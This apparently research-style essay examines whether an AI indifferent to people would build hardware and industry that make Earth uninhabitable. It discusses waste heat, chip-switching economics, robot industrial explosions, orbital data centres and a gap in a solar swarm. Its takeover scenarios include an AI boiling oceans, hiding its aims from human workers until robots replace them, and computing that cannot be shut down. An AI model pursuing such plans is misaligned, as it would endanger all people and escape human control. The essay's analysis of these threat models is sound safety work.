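But the AI could do this only once, and it would leave the planet much worse for computing. The steam would stay in the atmosphere, and its weight would raise surface pressure to more than 250 times today's. Water boils at a higher temperature under pressure, so the last of the ocean would not evaporate until the surface was above 370 °C. Ordinary silicon chips fail at far lower temperatures, so the AI would need other hardware or would have to move its computers elsewhere before the ocean was gone.

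The website calls the book's technologies speculative and presents the scenario as the authors' best guess at what is physically possible. Boiling the oceans is physically possible, but it is much less convincing as a prediction, because an AI would have to value a few years of extra power more than a planet where it could easily cool its machines. People would die even if the oceans never boiled, since the surface would become unsurvivable after a tiny fraction of the water had evaporated.

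### Whether the energy would run out first

One objection is that nobody could supply so much energy. The IEA reports shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips, which it thinks make very fast growth in data centres less likely over the next few years. Building power plants also takes much longer than writing software, and how quickly an AI could overcome this delay depends on how fast it could expand its industry.

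Fuel would also limit an AI that had only today's technology. Nachtrieb and Smith's table of resources lists about 640,000 exajoules of coal, oil, gas and uranium. At a thousand times today's energy use, the AI would exhaust this supply in about a year. Uranium from seawater could last for several centuries in reactors that used almost all of its energy.

Energy supply limits growth, but if an AI mastered deuterium fusion, that limit would be far above the level of energy use people could survive. The deuterium in the oceans could supply a thousand times today's energy use for about 25 million years. No company sells fusion power yet, and fusing deuterium alone is harder than fusing the deuterium-tritium mixture most developers plan to use first, but it is physically possible.

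An AI that wanted to protect people could keep the Earth cool by blocking some sunlight. At a thousand times today's energy use, a shade would need to block only about 16% of sunlight. Crops would grow more slowly, but most would survive, and an AI with that much industry could probably build the shade. Freitas dismissed giant sunshades in *Nanomedicine*, arguing that they would devastate photosynthesis, and he is right for very large amounts of heat. At about 6,000 times today's energy use, the AI's own heat would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so keeping the temperature steady would require total darkness.

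An AI that didn't care about people would have to decide how much heat its own hardware could tolerate. The liquid leaving Nvidia's Rubin servers is about 55 °C, around 40 degrees warmer than the Earth's average air temperature. If the planet warmed by 30 °C, the difference would shrink to 10 degrees, and outdoor radiators would need about four times as much surface to shed the same heat. This would be inconvenient, but radiators are a small part of a data centre, and the AI might prefer enlarging them to giving up most of its power.

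## The cost of replacing silicon and its supply chain

Any AI built in the next few years will start out on silicon chips, which already run in buildings where people work. Companies spent some 60 years building the supply chain for these chips, and people still run it. An AI that stays on silicon only has to keep that chain going, but one that switches would have to build another while silicon probably continued to improve. This is the main objection to step 4 of the argument, which says an AI would have the resources to build better hardware.

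Economists call this path dependence, meaning early choices last because people have already paid for what exists. Landry's side partly accepts this argument. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* predicts that the first self-sufficient machines will use silicon because its factories are widespread and expensive to replace. Yen thinks the machines might move to more complex compounds later, as automated chemistry improves.

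### A rule for switching

An AI should replace hardware that still works when

S × L > B + W,

where S is the yearly saving, L is the service life of the new hardware in years, B is the cost of building it, and W is the value of the output lost while waiting for it. The price of the old hardware doesn't appear, because the AI can't get that money back. Old machines therefore compete only on what they cost to run, while new ones also have to justify their purchase price.

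A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses about $0.53 billion of electricity a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware and the rest on things like cooling, buildings and land. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports other estimates of the total, including $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50 to 60 billion from Nvidia.

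Suppose someone invents a computer that does the same work using no electricity. If it lasts five years, it saves $2.6 billion. If it costs as much as today's hardware, B is $30 billion. Installing it might also close the site for three months. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running such a site costs about $8.5 billion a year, so if the owner values the site's output at no more than that, W is at most about $2.1 billion. Buying and installing the new computer would cost about 12 times as much as it saves in five years, so it would have to last about 60 years to be worth buying.

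Chips that halve the electricity bill would save only $1.3 billion over five years. Even if the switch caused no interruption, replacing working chips with them would make sense only if hardware were about 23 times cheaper than it is now, or electricity about 23 times more expensive.

Chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, though, and the owner has to replace them anyway. Then, halving the electricity bill justifies paying about 4% more for the new chips. An owner building a new site could justify paying even more, because chips that use less power also need less cooling and electrical equipment. If halving the power halved all the costs other than computing hardware, it would save another $7 billion, and the chips could cost just over a quarter more.

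Epoch AI's own model uses a higher electricity price, 8.34 cents, and assumes that the servers run at 71% of capacity on average. Electricity then costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total. That share rises if the chips last longer, because the site's total annual cost falls. Electricity is under 5% of $13 billion a year if the chips last three years, and about 8% of $7 billion if they last seven.

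The pressure to save energy is therefore weak at present, much weaker than the pressure to get more computing per dollar. Chips keep becoming more energy-efficient, but much of the gain comes from smaller transistors, which also provide more computing per dollar. The owner of a site that can't get a larger grid connection has a stronger reason to save energy, because any power saved can run more chips. A kilowatt-hour is then worth more to the owner than the 6 cents it costs.

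### What a new kind of chip needs

The calculation so far assumes that someone already sells the new hardware at today's prices. A new substrate would first need its own pure materials, manufacturing tools, tests and software, and a way to make it with very few faults.

Defects matter more as chips get larger. If they fall at random, the share of chips with none is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit area. A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres. At one defect per 10 square centimetres, 45% of these chips have none, but at one per square centimetre, only about one in 3,000 does. Designers can add spare parts so that a chip still works with a few defects, but a new process usually starts with many, and engineers have to find the causes one by one.

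Even a very intelligent AI would need time to test new chips. To be 95% confident that fewer than one chip in a thousand fails each year, it would have to run about 3,000 chips for a year without a failure. It could run 36,000 chips for a month instead, but that might miss a kind of wear that begins only in the third year. Running chips hotter than normal speeds up wear, but engineers need to understand the material before they can convert the results into years of ordinary use. Software is probably the easiest part for an AI, which could rewrite its own programs.

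According to Semiconductor Digest, a leading chip factory costs more than $20 billion, of which the building accounts for $4 to 6 billion. Its clean room can cover 40,000 square metres and contain 2,000 machines, each with about 50 pipes, cables and other connections. Building the factory takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, or about 17,500 people working for a year.

A company can build a chip factory in about 20 months in Taiwan, compared with 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States. Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at a firm that has worked on close to 300 chip factories, says experience is one of the main reasons. Builders in Taiwan do the same work every day, so their drawings can leave out half of what a Western drawing contains, and an AI would not find the missing details there.

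An AI could still learn how to build chip factories. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* reports that the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC took nearly five years to get its first Arizona factory into production and expects later ones there to take about two. Robots could share such lessons more easily than people do, because an AI that had learned to build one factory could copy what it knew to every other site.

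A $20 billion factory costs less than half as much as one large data centre, so its price alone would hardly stop an AI that ran a big industry. The factory's 2,000 machines are a bigger obstacle, because they come from specialised suppliers who designed them for silicon and have suppliers of their own. A very different substrate might need new versions of many of these machines before the first factory could open.

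### IBM's superconducting computers

IBM twice tried to replace the dominant technology with superconductors. *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) describes the first attempt, which used a switch called the cryotron. By the end of 1956 about 100 people were working on it. They built a 40-bit memory chip containing 135 cryotrons, but could not make insulating films reliably enough for larger circuits. IBM stopped in 1965. By then, magnetic memory looked at least as good.

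The second attempt used Josephson junctions, which are two superconductors separated by a very thin insulator. The junctions switch in less than a billionth of a second and use very little power. According to *Between research and development* (Mody 2016), the project had about 125 staff and cost about $20 million a year at its peak in the early 1980s. The US National Security Agency, which wanted faster machines for breaking Soviet codes, paid about a quarter of this.

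In 1980 IBM asked a team to predict how silicon chips would compare with Josephson chips over the next 15 years. The team estimated that a Josephson chip could one day be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip using the same power. But Josephson switches sometimes failed to reset, and silicon had already improved more than anyone had expected when the project began. At the end of the year, 12 of the 15 members of a review group voted to cancel the project. A new manager got two more years to work on manufacturing, but IBM ended the project in 1983.

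Silicon had a natural advantage because a good insulator grows on it readily, while growing one on the metals that Josephson junctions need is much harder. Silicon's performance also kept improving. If it doubled every two years, a rival three times as fast would lose its lead in just over three years, and one six times as fast in just over five, about as long as it might take to build factories and get them working well.

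An AI might do better than IBM. Joseph Logue, who took over as manager, thought the project had been run so badly that nobody could tell whether the technology was at fault, though most of the project veterans Mody met disagreed. More importantly, silicon will eventually stop improving. A rival technology that is three times better will then keep its lead, and an AI could spend decades developing it. IBM's failure is therefore better evidence about the next 20 years than about the next thousand.

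### Memory in 2026

The shortage of memory chips shows how slowly supply can respond even when the technology is familiar and profits are high. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix, the second-largest maker of memory chips, had an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%. Yet it warned that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Customers have already reserved more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

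Micron, another large maker, is supplying only about half the working memory its customers ask for, according to the head of its Japanese business. EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* reports that the company won't begin moving equipment into its new Hiroshima factory until the second half of 2028. Samsung and SK Hynix say that increasingly complex manufacturing limits how quickly they can expand (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). The head of a Taiwanese memory firm is a little more hopeful, and told Herbst (2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*) that supply might catch up in late 2028.

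Part of the delay, however, is the memory makers' choice. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on new capacity this year, a third more than last year, while returning 100 trillion won to its shareholders. Memory makers have good reason to be careful, since a factory takes years to build and may open just as prices collapse. Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026) describes investors already worrying about a surplus in July. An AI that planned to use every chip itself wouldn't have this worry, so it would probably have a shorter wait than the current shortage suggests.

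### Robots that build robots

All these costs are based on people doing the work. If an AI could do it with robots, and the robots could build more robots, it could multiply the number of mines, power plants and chip factories without waiting for more workers to be trained.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast this could go. He assumes that AI can do any work a person can, but that no other technology improves. A robot that costs $30,000 and works day and night in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. Production would then be limited by how quickly factories and machines could build more factories and machines, rather than by labour.

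Binder calculates this from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Steel mills, for example, buy machinery that is itself made of steel. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which interdependent industries can grow together if they reinvest everything they make. The table combines results from the essay and from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, which explains the method in full.

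| Assumptions | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Factories run at emergency levels, all output reinvested | About 11 months |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |
| Factories run as they do now, robots and computing cost ten times as much | Just over two years |

Other estimates that assume full automation are similar, including one from 2025 by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Binder's figures are for an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and energy. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, so he expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

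*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* describes ways to speed up industrial growth, including building cheaper machines that don't last as long and leaving out whatever factories contain only for human workers. The second gives an AI a financial reason to make its buildings unfit for people, but not to make the outside air unfit for them.

In the comments on Part 1, one reader argued that even a huge increase in spending might not quickly expand an industry as complex as chipmaking, and thought the limit might appear after a few doublings, if not at the first. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the machinery an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by building more chip factories in advance. He admitted that the problem might be hidden inside one of his larger categories.

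The critics have a good point, because the tables measure everything in dollars. They count a dollar of lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, the same as a dollar of forklifts, even though only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. Another reader pointed out that older kinds of chip don't need those advanced machines and would be easier to make in large numbers. An AI in a hurry might therefore choose less efficient chips, contrary to the prediction that it would converge on optimal hardware.

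Other objections concern whether people would let this happen. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation among nine possible reasons for growth to fall short. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the estimates start from robots that can already do every job, and nobody knows when those will exist. However, step 4 of the argument about hardware depends mainly on whether such an explosion is possible.

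### Cheap chips and scarce energy

The switching rule gives a different answer when industry can expand itself. Binder finds that chips and robots would be a small part of an automated economy's output, while expanding the electricity supply would take a great deal of equipment, especially without fossil fuels. Hardware could therefore become much cheaper relative to energy. The next table applies the rule to one gigawatt of working chips, assuming that the replacements use half the energy, last five years and cause no interruption.

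| Price of new chips | Price of electricity per kWh | Saved in five years | Replace the old chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion (today) | 6 cents | $1.3 billion | No |
| $3 billion | 6 cents | $1.3 billion | No |
| $3 billion | 60 cents | $13 billion | Yes |
| $0.3 billion | 6 cents | $1.3 billion | Yes |

But the rule gives a saving five years from now the same weight as one today, which is wrong for an industry that doubles every year. Money spent on replacing chips could instead go into new factories, which would double by next year and double again the year after. Discounted at that rate, five years of savings are worth only about as much as 1.4 years of undiscounted savings. Hardware would have to be about 80 times cheaper than now, rather than 23 times, to justify scrapping working chips to halve their energy use.

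Fast growth also weakens path dependence in one way. If the industry doubles every year, then after five years about 97% of its machines are less than five years old, so a better design can become dominant without replacing existing machines, as long as it is as quick to build as the old one. If a new kind of chip took two years longer to get into production, an industry that stopped growing to wait for it would end up a quarter of the size it could have been. It would make more sense for the AI to put a small share of its resources into research and keep building silicon with the rest.

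While the industry is growing, the hardware that spreads will be the kind that factories can copy fastest, which may not be the kind that does the most operations per joule. Once an energy shortage slows growth, efficiency becomes the deciding factor, and the best use of spare factories is to replace old chips with more efficient ones.

That point could be far off. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow about 300,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. A factor of 100 comes from AI using a much larger share of the world's electricity, and a factor of 3,000 comes from capturing more sunlight, which would require covering most of the planet with far better solar panels than today's. Growth on that scale takes about 18 doublings, while the thousandfold rise in energy use that would make most of the Earth unlivable takes ten.

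An AI that simply followed the switching rule could therefore make the planet too hot for people while still running mostly on silicon. The cost of a new substrate is a good reason to doubt that an AI would soon rebuild its hardware around the physical optimum, but it does little to protect people from an AI that keeps adding the kind of hardware it already has.

### How long people would be needed

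Landry's claim that machines have no use for human labour is wrong today. Chip factories take tens of millions of hours of human work to build, and an AI that lost its human workers now would also lose its computers over the following years as they broke down. As long as AI depends on human labour, even an AI that cared nothing for people would need many of them alive, with breathable air and food.

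In Binder's model, robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Fifty million robots working day and night would put in as many hours as about 200 million people, compared with a world workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. But an AI that only wanted to expand its own industry wouldn't have to replace workers it could do without, such as hairdressers and people who make consumer goods. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom, because robots would still be scarce.

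Some jobs may resist automation for longer. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, those who had lost their other work could move into those tasks, so output could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This gives people little protection, because at today's level of output those tasks would occupy only about 175 million people, and the AI would have no practical need for the rest.

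An AI's need for human workers also helps people only if they can refuse to work. The AI could pay its workers well, and most of them could not know what the machinery they were building was for. If it expected to replace them, it would have good reason to avoid a conflict until the robots were ready. The need for human labour is therefore more likely to delay the danger than to remove it. The delay would perhaps last several years after AI can run robots well, and longer if some part of the chip industry proves hard to automate.

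A delay could still be useful if people used it to find out what goals their AIs had, or to agree on limits. They could also try to prolong it by letting only humans do an essential step, such as making lithography machines. Binder doubts that bans on automation would hold, because a country that allowed robots would become vastly richer than its neighbours within a few years. A rule covering one rare machine from one supplier would be easier to enforce than a worldwide ban on robots, at least until somebody else learned to make the machine.

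## Data centres in orbit as a test case

Several companies now want to run AI in orbit, where people can't live without life support. Microsoft and some Chinese companies have already put servers on the seabed, but the plans for orbit are far larger. The companies' reasons for choosing orbit are some evidence about whether hardware does better outside the conditions people need, but weaker evidence about what an AI would do, because people are making the choice and hope to profit from it.

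### A few satellites and plans for a million

The hardware in orbit so far is tiny. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run a language model on them. Investors expect much more. *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (Jewett, 2026) reports that the company's valuation more than doubled in five months.

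In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put its own AI chips on satellites. A year later it booked a launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, according to *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026).

SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio use in the United States, for permission to launch up to a million satellites. The FCC (2026) quotes the company calling this a first step towards a civilisation "that can harness the Sun's full power". Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) reports that the satellites would generate 120 gigawatts. That is 120 kilowatts each, and the total is about twice the average power that the world's data centres used in 2025.

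The FCC approved part of SpaceX's application on 25 November 2026 and deferred the rest, according to *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (EconoTimes, 2026). SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). Six days after the approval, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for these satellites. Nvidia designed it with SpaceX, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

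### Powering and cooling one megawatt

A megawatt would run up to a thousand modern AI chips. To power them, the companies favour a *dawn-dusk orbit*, which follows the line between day and night so that the satellite is almost always in sunlight. Forethought estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground.

*Orbital Data Centers*, by Turyshev (2026) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that one megawatt of computing needs 5,640 square metres of solar panels. Forethought assumes cheaper silicon panels that lose about 8% of their power each year, like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites. By its figures, a megawatt would need about 8,100 square metres, slightly more than a football pitch.

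Nearly all of this power becomes heat, which the satellite has to radiate away. A white panel at 20 °C, radiating from both faces, emits 770 watts per square metre. It also absorbs some sunlight and some infrared from the Earth. Forethought first estimated the net heat loss at 633 watts per square metre. A reader of *Will we really put data centers in space?* (Parrack and finm, 2026), a summary of the study posted on the EA Forum, pointed out that white paint reflects sunlight but absorbs infrared, and that Forethought had counted the Earth's light on only one face of the panel. Correcting both mistakes reduces the net loss to 522 watts per square metre.

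Parrack agreed and suggested turning the radiators edge-on to the Sun to raise the figure to about 650 watts. The reader replied that the radiators would then pick up heat from the solar panels. The table applies the corrected formula to one megawatt of heat, without the radiators turned edge-on.

| Radiator temperature | Net heat lost per square metre | Area for one megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| −40 °C | 60 W | 17,000 m² |
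| 20 °C | 520 W | 1,900 m² |
| 40 °C | 750 W | 1,300 m² |
| 60 °C | 1,040 W | 960 m² |

Below about −50 °C, the panel would absorb more heat than it emitted. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of a company that develops self-assembling space structures, says in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) that space is "not cold in the way that the common conception thinks it is". To run below about −50 °C, a chip in low orbit would need a refrigerator and a warm radiator. As on Earth, the refrigerator would use more energy than the cold chip saved.

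Turyshev allows 2,500 square metres of radiator for a megawatt of computing, somewhat more than the table does. By either estimate, the radiators are much smaller than the solar panels. Their weight is less certain. The radiators on the International Space Station, designed in the 1990s, shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so a megawatt would require 77 tonnes of them. Forethought expects thin carbon-fibre radiators for a megawatt to weigh about 3 to 6 tonnes, including pumps and pipes, but nobody has yet flown radiators that light on the scale a data centre needs.

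### Radiation and broken chips

The atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field protect computers on the ground from most radiation. In orbit, radiation slowly damages chips and occasionally changes a stored bit. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Trillium AI chips by firing protons at them. They estimate that a well-shielded chip in Suncatcher's orbit would receive 750 rads, a unit of radiation dose, over five years. The memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, and a chip that received 15,000 rads had no permanent failure.

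Undetected errors were more common, at about one for every 17 rads, which would be nine a year in orbit. If a chip answered one query a second, about one answer in three million would be affected, which a chatbot could tolerate. Training may be more sensitive, because an error can carry over into everything the model learns afterwards. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say this needs more study.

Radiation is much stronger in higher orbits. Forethought estimates that even shielded chips could begin to degrade within one or two years at 800 to 1,000 kilometres. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) puts SpaceX's orbits at 500 to 1,002 kilometres, so the highest satellites would need thicker shielding or hardier chips.

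Ordinary breakdowns may cost more than radiation. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, as they did in a large cluster run by Meta, and that nobody repairs satellites. After five years, 38% of the chips would have failed (1 − 0.91⁵). An operator on Earth also has to buy replacement chips, but can plug them into the existing power and cooling systems. In orbit, each replacement needs new solar panels, radiators and a launch, so Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips.

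The real failure rate could be higher or lower. Microsoft's seabed servers broke down about an eighth as often as those on land, and satellites would also be free of dust, damp and mistakes by technicians. But the seabed servers didn't have to survive a rocket launch or years of radiation.

### Slow links

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Google wants links between neighbouring satellites to carry about 10 trillion bits a second, while the laser links now on sale carry between 1 billion and 100 billion bits a second.

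Flying the satellites closer together would let them exchange more data. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a receiver ten times closer collects up to a hundred times as much light, and more light can carry more data. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a cluster of 81 satellites, all within a kilometre of its centre and some only 100 to 200 metres from their neighbours. Holding such a tight formation in orbit would be new. They have sent 800 billion bits a second across a short gap in the laboratory.

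Forethought expects orbital data centres to start with *inference* (running trained models), because one satellite or a few can handle each request. Turyshev adds that the links to the ground limit what a satellite can usefully do. He thinks the most credible early uses are processing data that other satellites collect and adding computing to communications satellites. Competing with ground-based data centres for ordinary customers would be much harder.

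### The price of a launch

Most of the economic case depends on the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit, which Forethought estimates is now about $1,500. Forethought's first threshold is about $250, at which solar power in orbit would cost the same as power from an off-grid site on Earth.

In Forethought's model, a kilowatt of continuous power in orbit takes 17.6 kilograms of solar panels, which cost about $1,200 to make. On the ground, a kilowatt from solar panels with batteries and a backup gas turbine costs about $5,600 over five years. The difference is $4,400, so orbit breaks even at a launch price of $250 per kilogram. If the ground site used only solar panels and batteries, a kilowatt would cost about $20,300, mostly for batteries, and the break-even launch price would rise to around $1,090 per kilogram.

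Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit would cost $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour at a launch price of $50 per kilogram, less than any source on Earth today. But power is only one of the costs, so the next table gives Forethought's estimates for everything a one-gigawatt data centre needs over five years, including $25.6 billion of computing hardware.

| Location | Power source or launch price | Five-year cost |
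|---|---|---|
| Earth | Grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth | Solar, batteries and gas | $36.8 billion |
| Earth | Solar and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit | $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit | $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit | $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Orbit therefore becomes competitive overall at about $100 per kilogram, not $250. Even the cheapest orbital case saves only about a fifth, because the computing hardware costs the same everywhere. That case also assumes satellite builders can cut the servers' mass by more than half.

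These prices depend on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Forethought estimates that a launch would cost about $475 per kilogram if SpaceX threw the whole rocket away, $228 if it used each booster ten times, $93 if it used both stages ten times, and $51 if it used both 25 times. By early 2026, Starship had flown 11 times and SpaceX had begun to reuse its boosters, but it had not yet recovered and reflown the upper stage, which has to survive temperatures above 1,400 °C when it re-enters the atmosphere.

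### The sceptics' numbers

Turyshev estimates that an orbital data centre would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, and takes 40 as a typical figure. At that weight and a launch price of $1,500 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of computing would cost $60 billion. Launch and computing hardware together would cost more than twice as much as a site on Earth, not counting the cost of building the satellites. The consultancy BCG similarly estimates that orbital data centres would now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on the ground, and thinks they are unlikely to compete on cost even after realistic improvements.

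Turyshev estimates that infrastructure on Earth, such as buildings, power and cooling, costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt of computing. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an orbital data centre could spend $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match that. The lower end matches Forethought's first threshold, but Turyshev's figure has to cover building the satellite as well as launching it, and operating and communication costs would reduce this budget further. A dedicated launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs around $3,400 per kilogram.

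If Starship's launch cost falls to $100 per kilogram, the main disagreement becomes how much satellites cost to build. By Forethought's figures, everything except computing hardware costs between $11,200 and $16,900 per kilowatt at a data centre on Earth. At Turyshev's figure of 40 kilograms per kilowatt, orbit could match that only if building and launching a satellite cost no more than $280 to $420 per kilogram in total. Subtracting the launch cost leaves $180 to $320 per kilogram for thrusters, laser links, radiators, solar panels and assembly.

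A commenter on Parrack and finm's post, who follows orbital data centres for work, thought Forethought had underestimated how much more complex a satellite is than a building. They added that chips on Earth can be kept past five years if they are still useful, or replaced sooner if better ones appear, while chips in orbit last as long as the satellite does. The reader who had corrected the radiator formula thought Forethought had also overestimated the cost of cooling on Earth. These objections mostly count against orbit, which probably needs launch prices well below $100 per kilogram to compete.

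### Nineteen launches a day

Forethought's timetable is slower than Musk's 36 months. It estimates that orbital data centres could match today's costs on Earth within three to five years if Starship stays on track, but doesn't expect them to provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. It thinks they could provide much, perhaps most, of the new capacity added during the 2030s. These forecasts assume that AI doesn't transform the economy first.

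In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts during 2031. In the fast scenario, 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030, after a year with more than 10,000 launches. SpaceX launched 165 rockets in 2025, and the commenter who follows the field doubted that it could increase launches that much with an experimental vehicle. The commenter added that Blue Origin had recently lost its only launch pad, which the industry expected to delay it by a year.

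American regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough to put about half a gigawatt of data centres into orbit. If satellites last five years, keeping 120 gigawatts in orbit means replacing 24 gigawatts every year. At the same payload per launch, this would take about 7,000 launches a year, or 19 a day.

### Sunlight and permits

The companies want to build in orbit mainly because sunlight there is steady and building on Earth has become slow. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) reports that a new data centre in some places can wait 5 to 15 years for electricity. One licence can cover thousands of satellites in orbit, while each site on the ground needs its own permits. The commenter on satellite costs thought this advantage might not last, since companies can choose among many countries for ground sites but have few choices for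 launches.

The plans barely rely on cold. The designs do without cooling water by carrying large, warm radiators, though Smith's article on the FCC decision repeats the common belief that the satellites won't need water because space is so cold. Google plans to run its chips at "nominal temperatures". Forethought's coolant would circulate at 20 to 40 °C, and could go no higher than about 60 °C without overheating the chips. Nvidia's new platform is a version of its Rubin hardware, which also runs on Earth.

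For this hardware, orbit is worse than Earth in most other ways. It has no air or water to carry heat away, more radiation, slower connections and nobody to replace broken parts. This counts against step 3 of the argument, that the best surroundings for computing are hostile to life. Apart from the limited sunlight and the paperwork, the Earth's surface is an excellent place for a computer. Robots that could repair satellites would reduce orbit's disadvantage, but they would be just as useful on the ground.

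An AI that already controlled the Earth wouldn't need permits, so it would have one less reason than SpaceX to build in orbit. It could also cover farmland with solar panels without paying for the land. Parrack and finm suggest that an AI-driven industrial boom might delay the move to orbit, because burning oil and gas on Earth could be the fastest way to grow. Companies' plans for orbital data centres therefore don't show that an AI would move to orbit before damaging the Earth.

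### Protecting Earth or outgrowing it

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list lower land and water use among the benefits of computing in space. Forethought estimates that running 100 gigawatts of data centres on solar power would take 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres of land, and that an orbital system would cause much lower carbon emissions than gas-powered data centres on the ground. But rockets leave soot high in the atmosphere, and old satellites leave aluminium oxide when they burn up. At 100 gigawatts, Forethought expects 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide as the satellite networks companies already plan would produce, with uncertain effects on the ozone layer.

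Moving heat off the planet, which Zhu and Zhu see as a way to protect the biosphere, would make no noticeable difference yet. SpaceX's 120 gigawatts is about one eight-thousandth of the heat that Freitas thought the climate could take. It would matter only if computing grew thousands of times larger, and low orbit might not have room for that. Google's researchers think the dawn-dusk orbits could hold terawatts of computing, while it would take around 20,000 terawatts of waste heat to make most of the Earth unlivable. An AI that wanted that much power without heating the Earth would have to build much farther out.

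The opposite worry is that computers in space would no longer need the Earth or people. A reader of Forethought's newsletter imagined robots tending orbital data centres with unlimited energy and "no real way to shut them down". Forethought thinks satellites are harder to steal from than buildings but easier to destroy. That may be true of one satellite, but shooting down a million, with anti-satellite weapons that cost tens of millions of dollars each, would cost at least $10 trillion and fill their orbits with debris. Cutting the radio links would isolate the computers but leave them running.

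People could also stop launching replacements. On Forethought's assumptions, the satellites would lose 38% of their chips and a third of their solar power within five years. Every part comes from factories on Earth, so these data centres would depend on Earth at least as much as those on the ground, where technicians can keep old equipment going. This dependence would end only if machines could make chips, solar panels and more machines from material in space. None of the companies' current plans includes that.

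## Whether an AI would leave Earth habitable

Suppose an AI's best computers did need surroundings that would kill people. If the AI could mine and build in space, it could put those computers there and leave the Earth alone, and people would still be safe. Step 5 of the argument is the claim that it wouldn't do this.

The Sun gives out about 2 billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, and the Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of the planets. An AI wouldn't need the Earth's material to catch all that light. A sphere of Garrett's film, at 5 grams per square metre, would weigh about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms if it surrounded the Sun at Mercury's distance. That is less than a thousandth of the mass of Mercury. Some optimists about AI conclude from this that superintelligences would have no use for the Earth.

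### A gap in the swarm

Yudkowsky replied to these optimists in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). The Earth has a radius r of 6,400 kilometres and orbits at a distance d of 150 million kilometres, so it receives r²/4d², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, of the Sun's light. An AI that had enclosed the Sun in collectors would have to give up that share of the light to leave a gap for the Earth. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich, and that an AI likewise won't spare the Earth just because it would still have the rest of the Sun's light.

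The table makes the same comparison for smaller and larger concessions.

| What the AI gives up | Power | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |
| Sunlight on the world's cropland | 3 × 10¹⁵ W | 8 × 10⁻¹² | $1.40 |
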